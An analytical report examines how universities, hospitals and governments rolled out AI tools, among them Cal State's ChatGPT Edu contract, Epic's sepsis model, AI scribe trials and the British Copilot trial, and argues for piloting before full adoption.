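Cal State had spent about a year studying generative AI. An advisory committee first met in January 2024, and its report that summer recommended fair access to AI tools for all campuses. LAist counted three faculty members among the committee's roughly two dozen members. The committee also included a student representative, but the systemwide Cal State Student Association says nobody consulted or warned it before the contract was final. The university did not consult the faculty union either. A spokesperson told The Orion, a student newspaper, that this was unnecessary because lecturers could choose whether to use the tool, so their terms of employment had not changed.

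In *Unpacking AI at Scale with CSU and OpenAI*, a 2025 podcast from the university technology association EDUCAUSE, a host asked whether Cal State had begun with a small group of test users. Clark replied that the chancellor's office had treated itself as "the test case". This seems to have been the first step of the rollout rather than a trial before the purchase. Testing there could have exposed login problems, but it could show little about how students would study with ChatGPT, because the office is an administrative headquarters.

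Arizona State University had already tried a more gradual approach. Inside Higher Ed reported that the university had worked with OpenAI since early 2024 on hundreds of separate projects, which helped OpenAI design ChatGPT Edu. Cal State could have begun in the same way, with particular courses or offices.

In July 2025, officials told the trustees in *The CSU Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) that Cal State was piloting several other AI tools, which it had built itself for jobs such as making documents accessible and searching university policies. This fits the capability explanation, because each tool had a specific job to test. It fits the vendor explanation equally well, because no seller was offering a discount on tools Cal State had built.

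### Jobs and being first

Cal State's three main reasons for buying ChatGPT for everyone were equal access, jobs and leadership. Officials argued that employers would expect graduates to know how to use AI, and Clark told EDUCAUSE that he had heard this directly from employers on Cal State's AI workforce board. Apart from officials, the board's members were technology companies such as Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Most of them sell AI, and all of them gain from its spread. The companies may still be right about the job market, but having an account does not teach anyone to use AI well. By April 2026, only 0.7% of students and 16% of faculty had completed Cal State's voluntary training.

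The evidence that ChatGPT would improve learning was also thin. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) cited a Harvard study in which an AI tutor improved students' problem-solving. Researchers had customised that tutor for one physics course, while Cal State was buying a general chatbot for every subject.

Cal State announced that it would become the country's "first and largest AI-powered university system", and an internal planning document from December 2024 called the partnership "a huge branding opp". Clark told NPR that the document showed how carefully Cal State had chosen a vendor. A trial on two campuses would have brought much less publicity, although wanting good publicity does not prove that the decision was bad.

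Cal State had no outside deadline for adopting ChatGPT. It had financial reasons to be cautious, since it faced a $2.3 billion budget gap and was cutting courses. But the chancellor's office paid for ChatGPT from one-time funds, so the campuses did not have to find the money themselves.

### The argument for equal access

Equal access was Cal State's best argument. Some campuses were negotiating their own contracts with AI companies, while others could not afford to. Channel Islands, for example, could not pay $500,000 for campus-wide access. San Diego State could see who had signed up for ChatGPT with a university email address, and found a sharp divide between those who paid $20 a month for the better version and those who did not. Students and staff were also putting university work into personal accounts that Cal State's privacy terms did not cover.

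A pilot would therefore have withheld the licensed version from most students, who would have kept using ChatGPT with less privacy and, if they were poor, in a worse version. This is a stronger argument against a pilot than John Deasy's in Los Angeles. Many of ChatGPT's risks were present at Cal State before the contract, while a Los Angeles pupil outside a trial would have had no iPad and so would have faced none of the iPads' problems.

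But the protection reached only some of the students who used ChatGPT. In an autumn 2025 survey, about a quarter of them said they used Cal State's version. The Cal State Student Association's *CSU Students’ Response to the CSU AI Initiative* (2026) says that some students preferred the free version because they feared the university would monitor them. Chico State's chief information officer told The Orion that her campus did not actively monitor conversations but could look at detailed records in some circumstances, including investigations of broken university rules. A student worried about being accused of cheating might reasonably avoid the university's version.

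The evidence on inequality is mixed too. In the same survey, first-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, used AI regularly at nearly the same rate as others. Cal State's accounts can explain only part of that, since most students were not using them. San Diego State found a gap in who paid for better versions, and the survey's figures on regular use don't show whether that gap has closed.

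Equal access did not rule out a trial either. Cal State could have given everyone an account and tested how to use it, for example by building lessons around ChatGPT in some sections of a large course and comparing their exam results with those of the other sections. It could also have had half the campuses start a term later. Many students at Channel Islands and elsewhere waited until July 2025 anyway, and a planned delay would at least have provided a comparison. The trial would still have been valid if students outside it used the free version, because Cal State was paying for the difference between that version and ChatGPT Edu.

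### The faculty's reply

Martha Kenney and Martha Lincoln, professors at San Francisco State, led a petition against the contract. They argue that ChatGPT is the wrong tool for a university. Their petition on Action Network, *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans*, describes the product as a general-purpose chatbot that was not designed or trained for education. It also says that ChatGPT Edu is identical to the free version apart from its privacy and security features. That overstates the similarity, because the free version had tighter usage limits and less access to advanced features.

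Their objection about learning is more serious. Kenney told NPR that a chatbot that lets students take shortcuts is "cheating our students out of an education". A computer science student told NPR that she stopped using AI to write code after noticing that it was becoming a crutch. Lincoln also argued that a university that hands out ChatGPT implies that it is safe, although lawsuits in California blame the chatbot for suicides and psychological harm. Equal access doesn't answer either objection, because a harmful tool would still harm students if all of them had it.

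Lincoln also objected to the cost. In Government Technology's *Critics, Defenders Weigh in on Cal State University's AI Plans*, she said that her campus lacked counsellors and that students with mental health problems waited weeks or months to see one. The contract cost about $30 a year for each student and employee, which would not have paid for much counselling per person. The university still chose to spend the money during cuts, and the students' association complained that officials had not explained the choice.

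Other faculty supported the contract. Zach Justus of Chico State said that without it the university would be systematically favouring students with more money, and Taiyo Inoue, a mathematician at the maritime academy, argued that the risks were a reason for lecturers to be involved.

A pilot could have tested the claims about learning and perhaps some about safety, though it could easily have missed harms that affect very few users. It could not have settled objections to data centres' energy use or to training AI on copyrighted work, and some critics would have opposed the contract whatever the results.

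### What Cal State measured

Cal State counted activated accounts from the start. It had more than 93,000 by June 2025, over twice its projection for the launch, and more than 140,000 by September. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026), citing the news site EdSource, reports that about 47% of students and staff had activated accounts. At that rate, Cal State paid about $60 for each activated account in the second period, a quarter of what a personal subscription cost for a year. That is a good price, but activation is weak evidence of use. A student at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo told the Los Angeles Times that he had used his account once.

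In September 2025, seven months after the announcement, Cal State invited all its students and staff to take a survey designed by researchers at San Diego State. California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026) reports replies from 94,060 people, including 80,626 students, about one in six of all Cal State students. Participation was voluntary, and Cal State cautions that the respondents may not represent everyone.

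Among students, 64% said AI had helped their learning, about 35% said it had harmed their learning, and 65% were sceptical about AI in education. In separate questions, 56% of faculty reported that AI had a positive effect on their teaching and research, and 52% reported a negative effect. The researchers asked about AI in general, not whether Cal State should have bought ChatGPT, so supporters and opponents of the contract can both cite the results.

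None of this measures learning. A student who finishes an assignment faster with ChatGPT may feel that it helped but do worse on an exam without it. Before the renewal, Clark told LAist that Cal State had hired a firm to judge the return on its investment, partly by looking at student learning outcomes. After the renewal, California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* still listed measuring the effect on learning outcomes as a next step.

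The best chance of useful evidence came from 63 faculty projects, which shared $3 million in grants. Lecturers tried AI in particular courses, from computer networks to American Indian studies, and most planned to study the results. The projects resembled small pilots, but they started after Cal State had bought access for everyone.

### Who found the problems

Students and lecturers discovered the problems in their own courses. One professor might require AI while another reported students for using it, and students sometimes learned the rule only after breaking it. In the survey, two-thirds of students disagreed that their professors taught them how to use AI effectively. At Cal State Bakersfield, the dean of students for academic integrity saw a steady rise in reports of improper use. At San José State, the writing centre's coordinator built a tool that helps students disclose how they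 have used AI, after tutors told her that professors had penalised students for using it.

A state legislative committee questioned Cal State officials in August 2025. In February 2026, its chairman introduced a bill that would require training for any AI product a campus deploys. Katie Karroum, an officer of the students' association, said students were being treated like "test rats" because there was no policy or guidance.

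The contract didn't cause all of these problems. Students had already been using ChatGPT for two years, and lecturers would have disagreed about AI anyway. But by signing the contract, the university endorsed a tool that many of its professors forbade. A one-term pilot on two or three campuses would probably have shown that students needed clear rules before they got accounts. In May 2026, 15 months after the announcement, Cal State was still promising clear and consistent guidance.

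### The renewal

In April 2026, Cal State would not say whether it would renew the contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses* (2026). By then, the petition against renewal had more than 3,300 signatures, over half of them from students and staff. In May, Cal State renewed for three years at $13 million a year. LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* reports that Cal State can cancel each year with notice, and that the new contract covers 675,000 users, up from 500,000, including students for up to a year after they graduate.

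Cal State listed privacy first among its reasons for staying with OpenAI, followed by continuity for people already using ChatGPT, price, room for more users, and the chance to keep exploring uses for AI. The new contract costs about $1.60 per user per month. The closest competitor had asked for $8, or about $65 million a year for the same number of users.

A rival could have beaten OpenAI on some of these tests, such as price or privacy terms. But continuity will always favour the company that already has the contract, and more strongly each year. An activation rate of about half evidently didn't count heavily against renewal, since Cal State bought room for more people. The advisory committee and its three subcommittees could have rejected renewal, but they recommended it unanimously.

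These criteria could have led Cal State to change suppliers, but because none of them concerned learning, they were unlikely to lead it to decide that its students would learn more without a university chatbot. Clark dismissed the petition as unrepresentative and cited the survey as evidence of strong support for AI. He had a point about the petition, which a tiny fraction of students and staff had signed, but the survey included no question about the contract and so was not evidence of support for it.

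The yearly right to cancel is useful only if Cal State collects evidence that might persuade it to cancel. The researchers repeated their survey in 2026, which will show how opinions are changing. Grades, exam results and course pass rates would be more informative, and Cal State already records most of them.

Opposition continued after the renewal. *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026) reported a protest at San Diego State in October. The following month the University of California, the state's other large public university system, also bought ChatGPT Edu for all its students and faculty, over faculty objections. It pays $1.2 million a year, less than a tenth of what Cal State pays (Daily Bruin, *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs*, 2026). At that price, the licence fee alone is almost no reason to run a trial first.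 The larger losses are the time lecturers spend redesigning courses and whatever students fail to learn, neither of which appears in the contract.

### Whole countries

Governments made even larger commitments in late 2025. In December xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it would put its Grok chatbot into more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over two years, for over a million pupils. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, called his country "a testbed for innovation". But xAI and the government announced the full scale before the tutoring system had been developed. South Korea had similarly promised AI textbooks before publishers had written them. The two-year timetable allows for stages, but the announcement did not specify a point at which poor results would stop the expansion.

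Singer (2026), in *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns*, described two other deals from November 2025. In the United Arab Emirates, Microsoft promised AI tools and training for over 200,000 students and educators. In Kazakhstan, a financial services company announced an agreement with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT Edu to 165,000 educators. Limiting the Kazakh deal to teachers lowers the risk to children. Singer reports only a total for each country, so it is unclear whether either deal began in stages.

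Iceland came closest to running a pilot. Several hundred teachers began trying Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude for tasks such as planning lessons, and researchers at the University of Iceland were to study how the teachers used the tools. Pupils did not get access, partly because officials worried that they would think less for themselves.

As at Cal State, many students in Estonia were already using chatbots. A poll had found that more than 90% of its high school students used them for schoolwork. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on a version that answers pupils' questions with further questions instead of the solution. Teachers trained on ChatGPT and Gemini in what the programme called its pilot phase, and students at some high schools then had a training day and started using the tools. This was a staged rollout rather than a pilot, because Estonia had already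 launched a national programme. It still gave teachers some practice before their pupils had official accounts, which many lecturers at Cal State did not get.

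## AI note-taking and other generative tools in hospitals

In 2025, many American hospitals were giving doctors software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. Some tried it on a small group first, and at least two health systems ran randomised trials. Hospitals had often been less careful with an older and much narrower kind of AI, a model that warns staff about sepsis.

### The sepsis model in Epic's records

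Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in hospital has it, and prompt treatment can save lives, but doctors find it hard to recognise early. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, which gives managers another reason to want a warning system. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that calculates a risk score from each patient's electronic record every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

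Researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test three years later. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

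The researchers also calculated how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. A coin toss would get this right 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to predict what doctors had already noticed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to hospitals and patients.

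Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss even more sepsis cases.

The Michigan team needed only the model's scores and past patients' records to run this test. A hospital with a few competent analysts could have done the same before it switched on the alerts. The model had a single task, and the records showed whether it performed that task correctly, so this case, like that of the mammogram software, counts against the capability explanation.

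In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using data on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It scored a patient with sepsis above one without 82 to 92% of the time, and it beat the original at every site. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, 74 to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Catching that share required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or send its staff too many alerts. An earlier University of Michigan comparison, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the original model did worse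 at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

By August 2025, six months before Wong and colleagues published, 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study. Epic had tested the second version at three sites, but hospitals again adopted the model widely before outsiders had checked it at several sites.

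The four health systems did show how to run a cheap trial. After they switched to the new model, they kept the old one running in the background, calculating scores that staff never saw. A hospital can run a new model the same way and compare its predictions with what happens to patients before anyone relies on it.

### Tools that arrive with the record system

A hospital that buys a separate product normally has to compare bids, check security and connect the software to its patient records. At each step, somebody can ask for evidence that the product works. The hospital skips most of these steps for a new feature in its record system, because it has already chosen the vendor, signed a contract and trained its staff. The HITECH payments helped put most American hospitals in this position.

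According to a survey report by ONC, the US government's health-technology office, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their records in 2024, and 80% of those got at least some of it from their record vendor. Among customers of the market-leading vendor, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals.

A hospital's own rules can also favour existing vendors. At Parkview Health, based in Fort Wayne, Indiana, anyone who wants a new AI tool must first check whether a vendor Parkview already trusts offers something comparable, according to *The AI pilot era is over for health systems* in Becker's Hospital Review. This is a sensible way to control costs and keep out unapproved software, but it also gives the familiar vendor's product an advantage unrelated to how well anyone has tested it.

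Many hospitals do test these tools. A study led by Paige Nong, reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, found that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on data from their own health system. Only 44% had checked for bias, such as a model working less well for some groups of patients. According to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works, hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to run such checks.

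ONC's figures for 2024 are higher, with 82% of hospitals evaluating accuracy, 74% evaluating bias and 79% monitoring models after introducing them. This is partly because ONC included hospitals that tested only a few of their models, while Nong's team counted only tests on local data. ONC found that 71% of hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% did so for bias, both up from 2023.

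About half of the hospitals answered ONC's survey, usually through their head of information technology, who may not know about every lapse or may not want to report it. Customers of the market-leading vendor were more likely than others to report local testing, so getting a model from the record vendor does not stop a hospital from checking it. But a hospital could report local testing even if it tested a model a year after switching it on. The questions covered models that produce a score or a classification, and a page of generated text is harder to check.

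### From conversation to signed note

An AI scribe, which the British health service calls ambient voice technology, drafts clinical notes from consultations. In the products that NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes, a microphone, often in a smartphone, records the conversation between clinician and patient. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, sometimes with each speaker labelled. A large language model then condenses the transcript into a note that follows a template, and it may also draft a letter to the patient or suggest codes for the conditions discussed. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and approves it before it goes into the patient's record.

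Mistakes can enter at every stage. An accent or a noisy room can cause errors in the transcript. The language model can leave out a symptom or add something nobody said. The clinician is supposed to catch these errors, but a doctor with a full waiting room may read the draft quickly, and omissions are easy to miss because nothing on the page looks wrong.

Regulators often treat scribes as office software, partly because a clinician reviews the result. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) classifies a scribe by what its manufacturer intends it to do. Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts a discharge letter or matches spoken terms to codes. It is a device if it orders tests without asking the clinician or suggests diagnoses.

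In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises conversations becomes a medical device if its maker markets it with the claim that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", although the software is identical. The agency also warns that manufacturers can add functions after a hospital has bought the product, and that language models sometimes produce output their makers did not intend. It expects manufacturers to design against this, but largely leaves the safe use of products outside the device rules to the hospitals that buy them.

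The MHRA published this guidance in July 2026. The earlier English position was stricter. Sinclair McAusland explained in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* that scribes counted as devices if they produced summaries for a medical purpose. Few sellers seem to have taken much notice. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 scribes on offer to British clinicians in November 2025, and sellers had explicitly claimed Class I device status, the lowest class, for only nine. American law makes a similar distinction in its exemption for record software. So nobody outside the hospital is likely to insist on a trial of an ordinary scribe.

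### What the early pilots measured

AI scribes spread quickly. *Beyond human ears* mentions one large health system where more than 7,000 physicians used them in over 2.5 million visits in 14 months. Many systems began with pilots, but these mostly tested whether doctors saved time and liked the product. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review of early studies, found that three had fewer than 30 participants and two had around 100.

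Some of the small studies were very encouraging. In one, 19 clinicians who used a scribe in more than 60% of their visits spent 28.8% less time on documentation. But these were the keenest users, and the study compared their times with their own earlier ones.

The largest study in the review, with 3,442 physicians, had a comparison group. Note-writing time per visit fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among colleagues without a scribe over the same period. Most of the users' 30-second improvement would probably have happened anyway, and the scribe could account for about 12 seconds of it.

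Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, compared AI scribes while rolling them out to its practices in phases from early 2024, according to *Comparative effectiveness of ambient documentation tools in primary care*. While moving users of its first scribe to a newer version, it invited all its primary care clinicians to try two competing products and assigned each volunteer to one of them. The comparison could help it choose between scribes, but it was already giving them to more practices at the time.

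### The randomised trials

UCLA Health, the University of California's health system in Los Angeles, ran a trial of AI scribes from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or write notes as usual.

Physicians using the AI scribe Nabla cut the time they spent writing each note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Physicians without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, so Nabla accounted for roughly 23 seconds of the reduction. DAX, another AI scribe, made no clear difference. Physicians used the scribes in only about three visits in ten, so the time saved on notes that scribes drafted may have been larger. Both groups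 with scribes reported somewhat less burnout, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm that.

On average, physicians said the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often missing information or wrong pronouns. They reported one mild safety event in about 15,000 visits with a scribe. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers relied on physicians to report errors in notes they had checked themselves, so the results exclude any omissions the physicians didn't notice.

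The UCLA trial was a real pilot, with a comparison group and a decision that depended on the results. According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, UCLA planned to introduce the "selected tool" across the whole system in spring 2025. That wording suggests that UCLA had more or less decided to buy a scribe and ran the trial to choose which one.

Between August 2024 and March 2025, the University of Wisconsin's health system, UW Health, tested an AI scribe made by Abridge. It randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start in one of three waves, so it could compare those using the scribe with those still waiting. According to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, burnout scores fell and clinicians spent 30 fewer minutes a day on documentation. UW Health then extended the scribe to about 800 clinicians.

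The 30-minute figure is probably too high. Afshar and Baumann (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that converting the time records to a standard working day created some extreme values. When they removed the most extreme 0.5%, the saving fell to 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes. A similar correction left no clear effect on work outside normal hours. The saving on notes is still worth having, and the AI scribe also reduced the number of clinicians using more expensive remote human scribes from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million.

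Before its trial of an AI scribe, UW Health caught a fault that would have been much more troublesome at full scale. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes a preparatory phase in which staff audited whether notes supported the diagnosis codes on the bill. After a change to a note template, documentation accuracy fell from 79% to 35%. It recovered after the team redesigned the template and retrained users. The fault came from how UW Health had combined the scribe with its own templates and had little to do with how well the language model wrote, so a trial elsewhere would not have found it.

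Afshar and Baumann also note that the vendor controls the scribe and can update it without notice, so clinicians may be using a different product in week 15 than in week 2. For this reason, the researchers checked every two weeks for sudden changes in how long clinicians spent on notes and how often they used the scribe. A hospital that does this can notice when the results of its pilot no longer apply.

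Larger studies without random assignment suggest similar or smaller savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a two-year comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at five American hospitals. Users spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation and saw one extra patient every two weeks, which brought in about $167 a month per user. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, doubted that such modest time savings could fully explain the drops in burnout that other studies had found.

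### Whether the notes are any good

Time is easy to measure because the record system logs it. Note quality is harder to measure, and the best evidence on it arrived after AI scribes were already common. In April 2026, researchers from the Veterans Health Administration published a test using audio recordings of five simulated primary care visits. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases.

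The largest gap was in a case of acute back pain, where the clinicians scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes scored 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers made some of the recordings difficult on purpose. According to NEJM Clinician, two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. These conditions are ordinary in a clinic, so it was reasonable to include them, but the average scores are probably lower than they would have been with five clear recordings.

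The raters compared finished human notes with drafts that no clinician had corrected. The clinicians were also writing from a recording, with no patients waiting. The study therefore cannot show that doctors with a scribe write worse notes than doctors without one, but it does show how much doctors need to correct when they review the drafts. A hospital that pilots a scribe could have colleagues score a sample of signed notes from doctors with and without one, without telling them which were which. UW Health graded notes on a large scale, but used a language model to do it. The average accuracy score was 4.4 out of 5, a much more favorable result than in the veterans' study.

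### Parkview's 18 features

Parkview Health introduced AI note-taking across its whole system in early 2025, before either randomised trial had published results. In October it switched on 18 generative AI features in its Epic records at once, for every provider in its clinics, emergency departments and hospital wards. Mark Mabus, the chief medical informatics officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that Parkview had "moved from limited pilots to broad access". The article doesn't report what the pilots measured or found.

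Parkview trained staff department by department, cut back routine technical support to free people for the launch, and compared the job to installing a new record system. It also has a committee that deals with problems as they arise. These steps help people use the features, and the committee may catch faults. But because 18 features start together and no group goes without them, Parkview would struggle to work out which ones helped. If the average time spent on records fell, one useful feature could account for the drop while several others wasted time.

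Parkview had no obvious need to start all the features at once. Epic had built them into software Parkview already used, and each had its own task, so Parkview could have given six of them to half its departments and compared the results. Mabus said, "It's here. Use it," and gave efficiency and a return on the investment as the reasons for the speed.

Parkview's evidence by early 2026 was about how much staff used the AI tools. Parkview processed about 60,000 tokens a month before October and 3 million in January. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, so the increase shows little more than that staff tried the features more. About a third of providers used the tools heavily, a third occasionally, and a third hardly at all. Mabus planned more training for the last two groups. Some of those providers may need it, but others may have tried the features and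 found them unhelpful, and a pilot would have been a good time to ask them why they weren't using the tools more.

### England's four-month pilots

NHS England, which runs England's health service, first published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The current version limits pilots to four months and forbids hospitals to use pilots to avoid safety and privacy rules. Staff must review every draft, and hospitals should collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Four months is long enough to measure time savings, which UCLA did in two, but too short to see how carefully clinicians still read the drafts after a year.

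Hospitals can choose from a national registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England only checks that their submissions are complete, so hospitals have to look for evidence themselves. Lee Massie, head of IT at Oxford University Hospitals, said that doctors in some clinics had more time with patients but that he had "real concerns" about how AI scribes transcribe complex medical language (Horton, 2026, *Public sector leaders warn AI adoption must move beyond pilots*).

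In July 2026 NHS England went further and announced national support for hospitals to adopt scribes, beginning with outpatient clinics. Its letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) mentions this alongside the government's ambition for the NHS to become "the most AI-enabled health system in the world". This is a clear but mild example of policy framing, because the letter sets no deadline and leaves the decision to each hospital. The letter also tells hospital boards to monitor the risks and to make sure their contracts let them respond when a supplier updates its model.

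An independent evaluation is under way, but its results aren't due until February 2027, seven months after that announcement. *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of four NHS organisations that will measure time, costs and staff experience. The study also aims to identify what further evidence is needed to recommend a national rollout with confidence. It won't assess whether the notes are accurate or ask patients about their experience.

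Morris and colleagues say that random assignment is not feasible, and they plan to recruit organisations that already use AI scribes. They will compare clinics with and without scribes, or the same clinics before and after adoption. These methods are reasonable for the situation, but UCLA and UW Health got clearer answers by randomising clinicians before most of them had a scribe.

### Ontario's 4%

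Ontario tested AI scribes before doctors bought them but gave the results almost no weight. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors from which healthcare providers could buy. During the approval process, each scribe produced notes from two simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. In May 2026 the province's auditor general, Shelley Spence, published a special report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*. Her office found problems with the accuracy of all 20 approved scribes, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Some notes were incomplete and others contained invented information.

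The scoring explains how all the vendors passed. The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for as much as 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. Because accuracy could hardly change the decision, the test was closer to a demonstration than to a pilot.

Supply Ontario was also lenient about paperwork. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that 11 of the 20 vendors did not submit the outside security reports or certification they were supposed to provide. Supply Ontario approved five vendors that had not submitted required assessments of security threats or privacy. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, doctors who use scribes argue that this reliance on vendors' own information was the most important finding, ahead of the invented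 details that made the headlines.

Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, objected that the tests were several years old and that newer scribes are better. He is probably right that today's products make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't justify the scoring. If scribes change so much in a few years, a single test at purchase soon goes out of date, and somebody has to keep testing the versions doctors use. Spence knew what scribes could get wrong. When she saw her doctor about a change in her voice and found a scribe in use, she asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards.

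### Tools that give medical advice

A scribe has one main job, so it is fairly easy to test even though a general-purpose model does the writing. Software that advises on any patient is harder to test, but a Kenyan trial shows that clinics can run an experiment with that too. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Researchers randomly assigned clinical officers, who see most of the patients there, to work with or without help from a large language model. The patients could have almost any acute complaint, but the researchers did not need a separate trial for each disease because they could compare the two groups of clinicians as a whole.

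Patients also take medical advice from AI without any hospital deciding that they should. Someone with chest pain can ask a chatbot at home whether to go to an emergency department, and no hospital can pilot that chatbot or switch it off. A hospital may never learn of a wrong answer, because a patient who stays at home does not appear in its records, and one who arrives later and sicker may not mention the chatbot. Researchers can give a chatbot invented cases and compare its advice with doctors' judgements, but this does not test which symptoms real patients would type in or whether they would follow the advice. The company that runs the chatbot is in the best position to try a new health feature on a limited group first, because it controls who gets the feature and when.

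## Chatbots for civil servants in the United States and Britain

The British government started with a trial of Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. About 20,000 staff used it in the last three months of 2024, and officials gathered the results. A year later, the US Defense Department began by offering a chatbot to almost its whole workforce, about three million people, on a single day. The two products do much the same things, and both governments hoped to cut the time staff spend on routine paperwork.

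### How Britain arrived at 26 minutes a day

The Government Digital Service, which leads shared technology work across the British government, ran the Copilot trial in 12 public bodies. Its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), estimated that Copilot saved users an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without it.

The 26 minutes came from a survey in which users estimated how much time they had saved, which is hard to judge. Someone may remember the email that Copilot drafted in seconds and forget the 15 minutes they spent correcting a summary. The survey also had no comparison group, which matters because in UCLA Health's trial even the doctors without an AI scribe got faster.

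If the estimate were right, the 20,000 users would together be saving the working time of more than 1,000 full-time staff. A gain that large should lead to improvements such as shorter queues or faster replies, but the survey did not measure these.

The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at 1,000 licences over the same months. It gave most of them to volunteers and about 30% to randomly chosen staff. Its users were also mostly satisfied, at 72%. The evaluators then watched some users and non-users do the same tasks. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, though they saved very little time on emails. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than non-users, even though users who kept diaries had reported saving time on data analysis.

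The department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. This does not rule out a benefit, because the trial was short, few people did the timed tasks, and a few minutes saved on emails are hard to trace in a ministry's output. The Excel result shows how far users' estimates can be from measured times.

### "Scan, pilot, scale"

British policy at the time favoured trials. In January 2025 the government endorsed the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for it. Under the plan, the public sector was to "scan, pilot, scale", meaning that officials should look for promising tools, try them quickly and spread the ones that work. The slogan puts the trial before full access, but omits what to do if a tool doesn't work.

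The Copilot trial could have stopped a rollout, because it covered a fixed number of people for three months and the government had not committed itself to licences for the whole civil service. But a disappointing result might not have reached the people deciding. The government publicised the 26-minute time saving in June 2025, and the business department published its less flattering evaluation later that summer. An official in another department who had seen only the June figure would have had little reason to doubt that Copilot was worth buying.

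In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, had already criticised the lack of any systematic way to gather lessons from pilots. It also found few examples of departments successfully adopting AI at scale, and pointed to old computer systems and poor data as obstacles. A year earlier the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, had surveyed 87 public bodies. It found that 37% were using AI, usually for one or two purposes, and 70% were piloting it or planning to.

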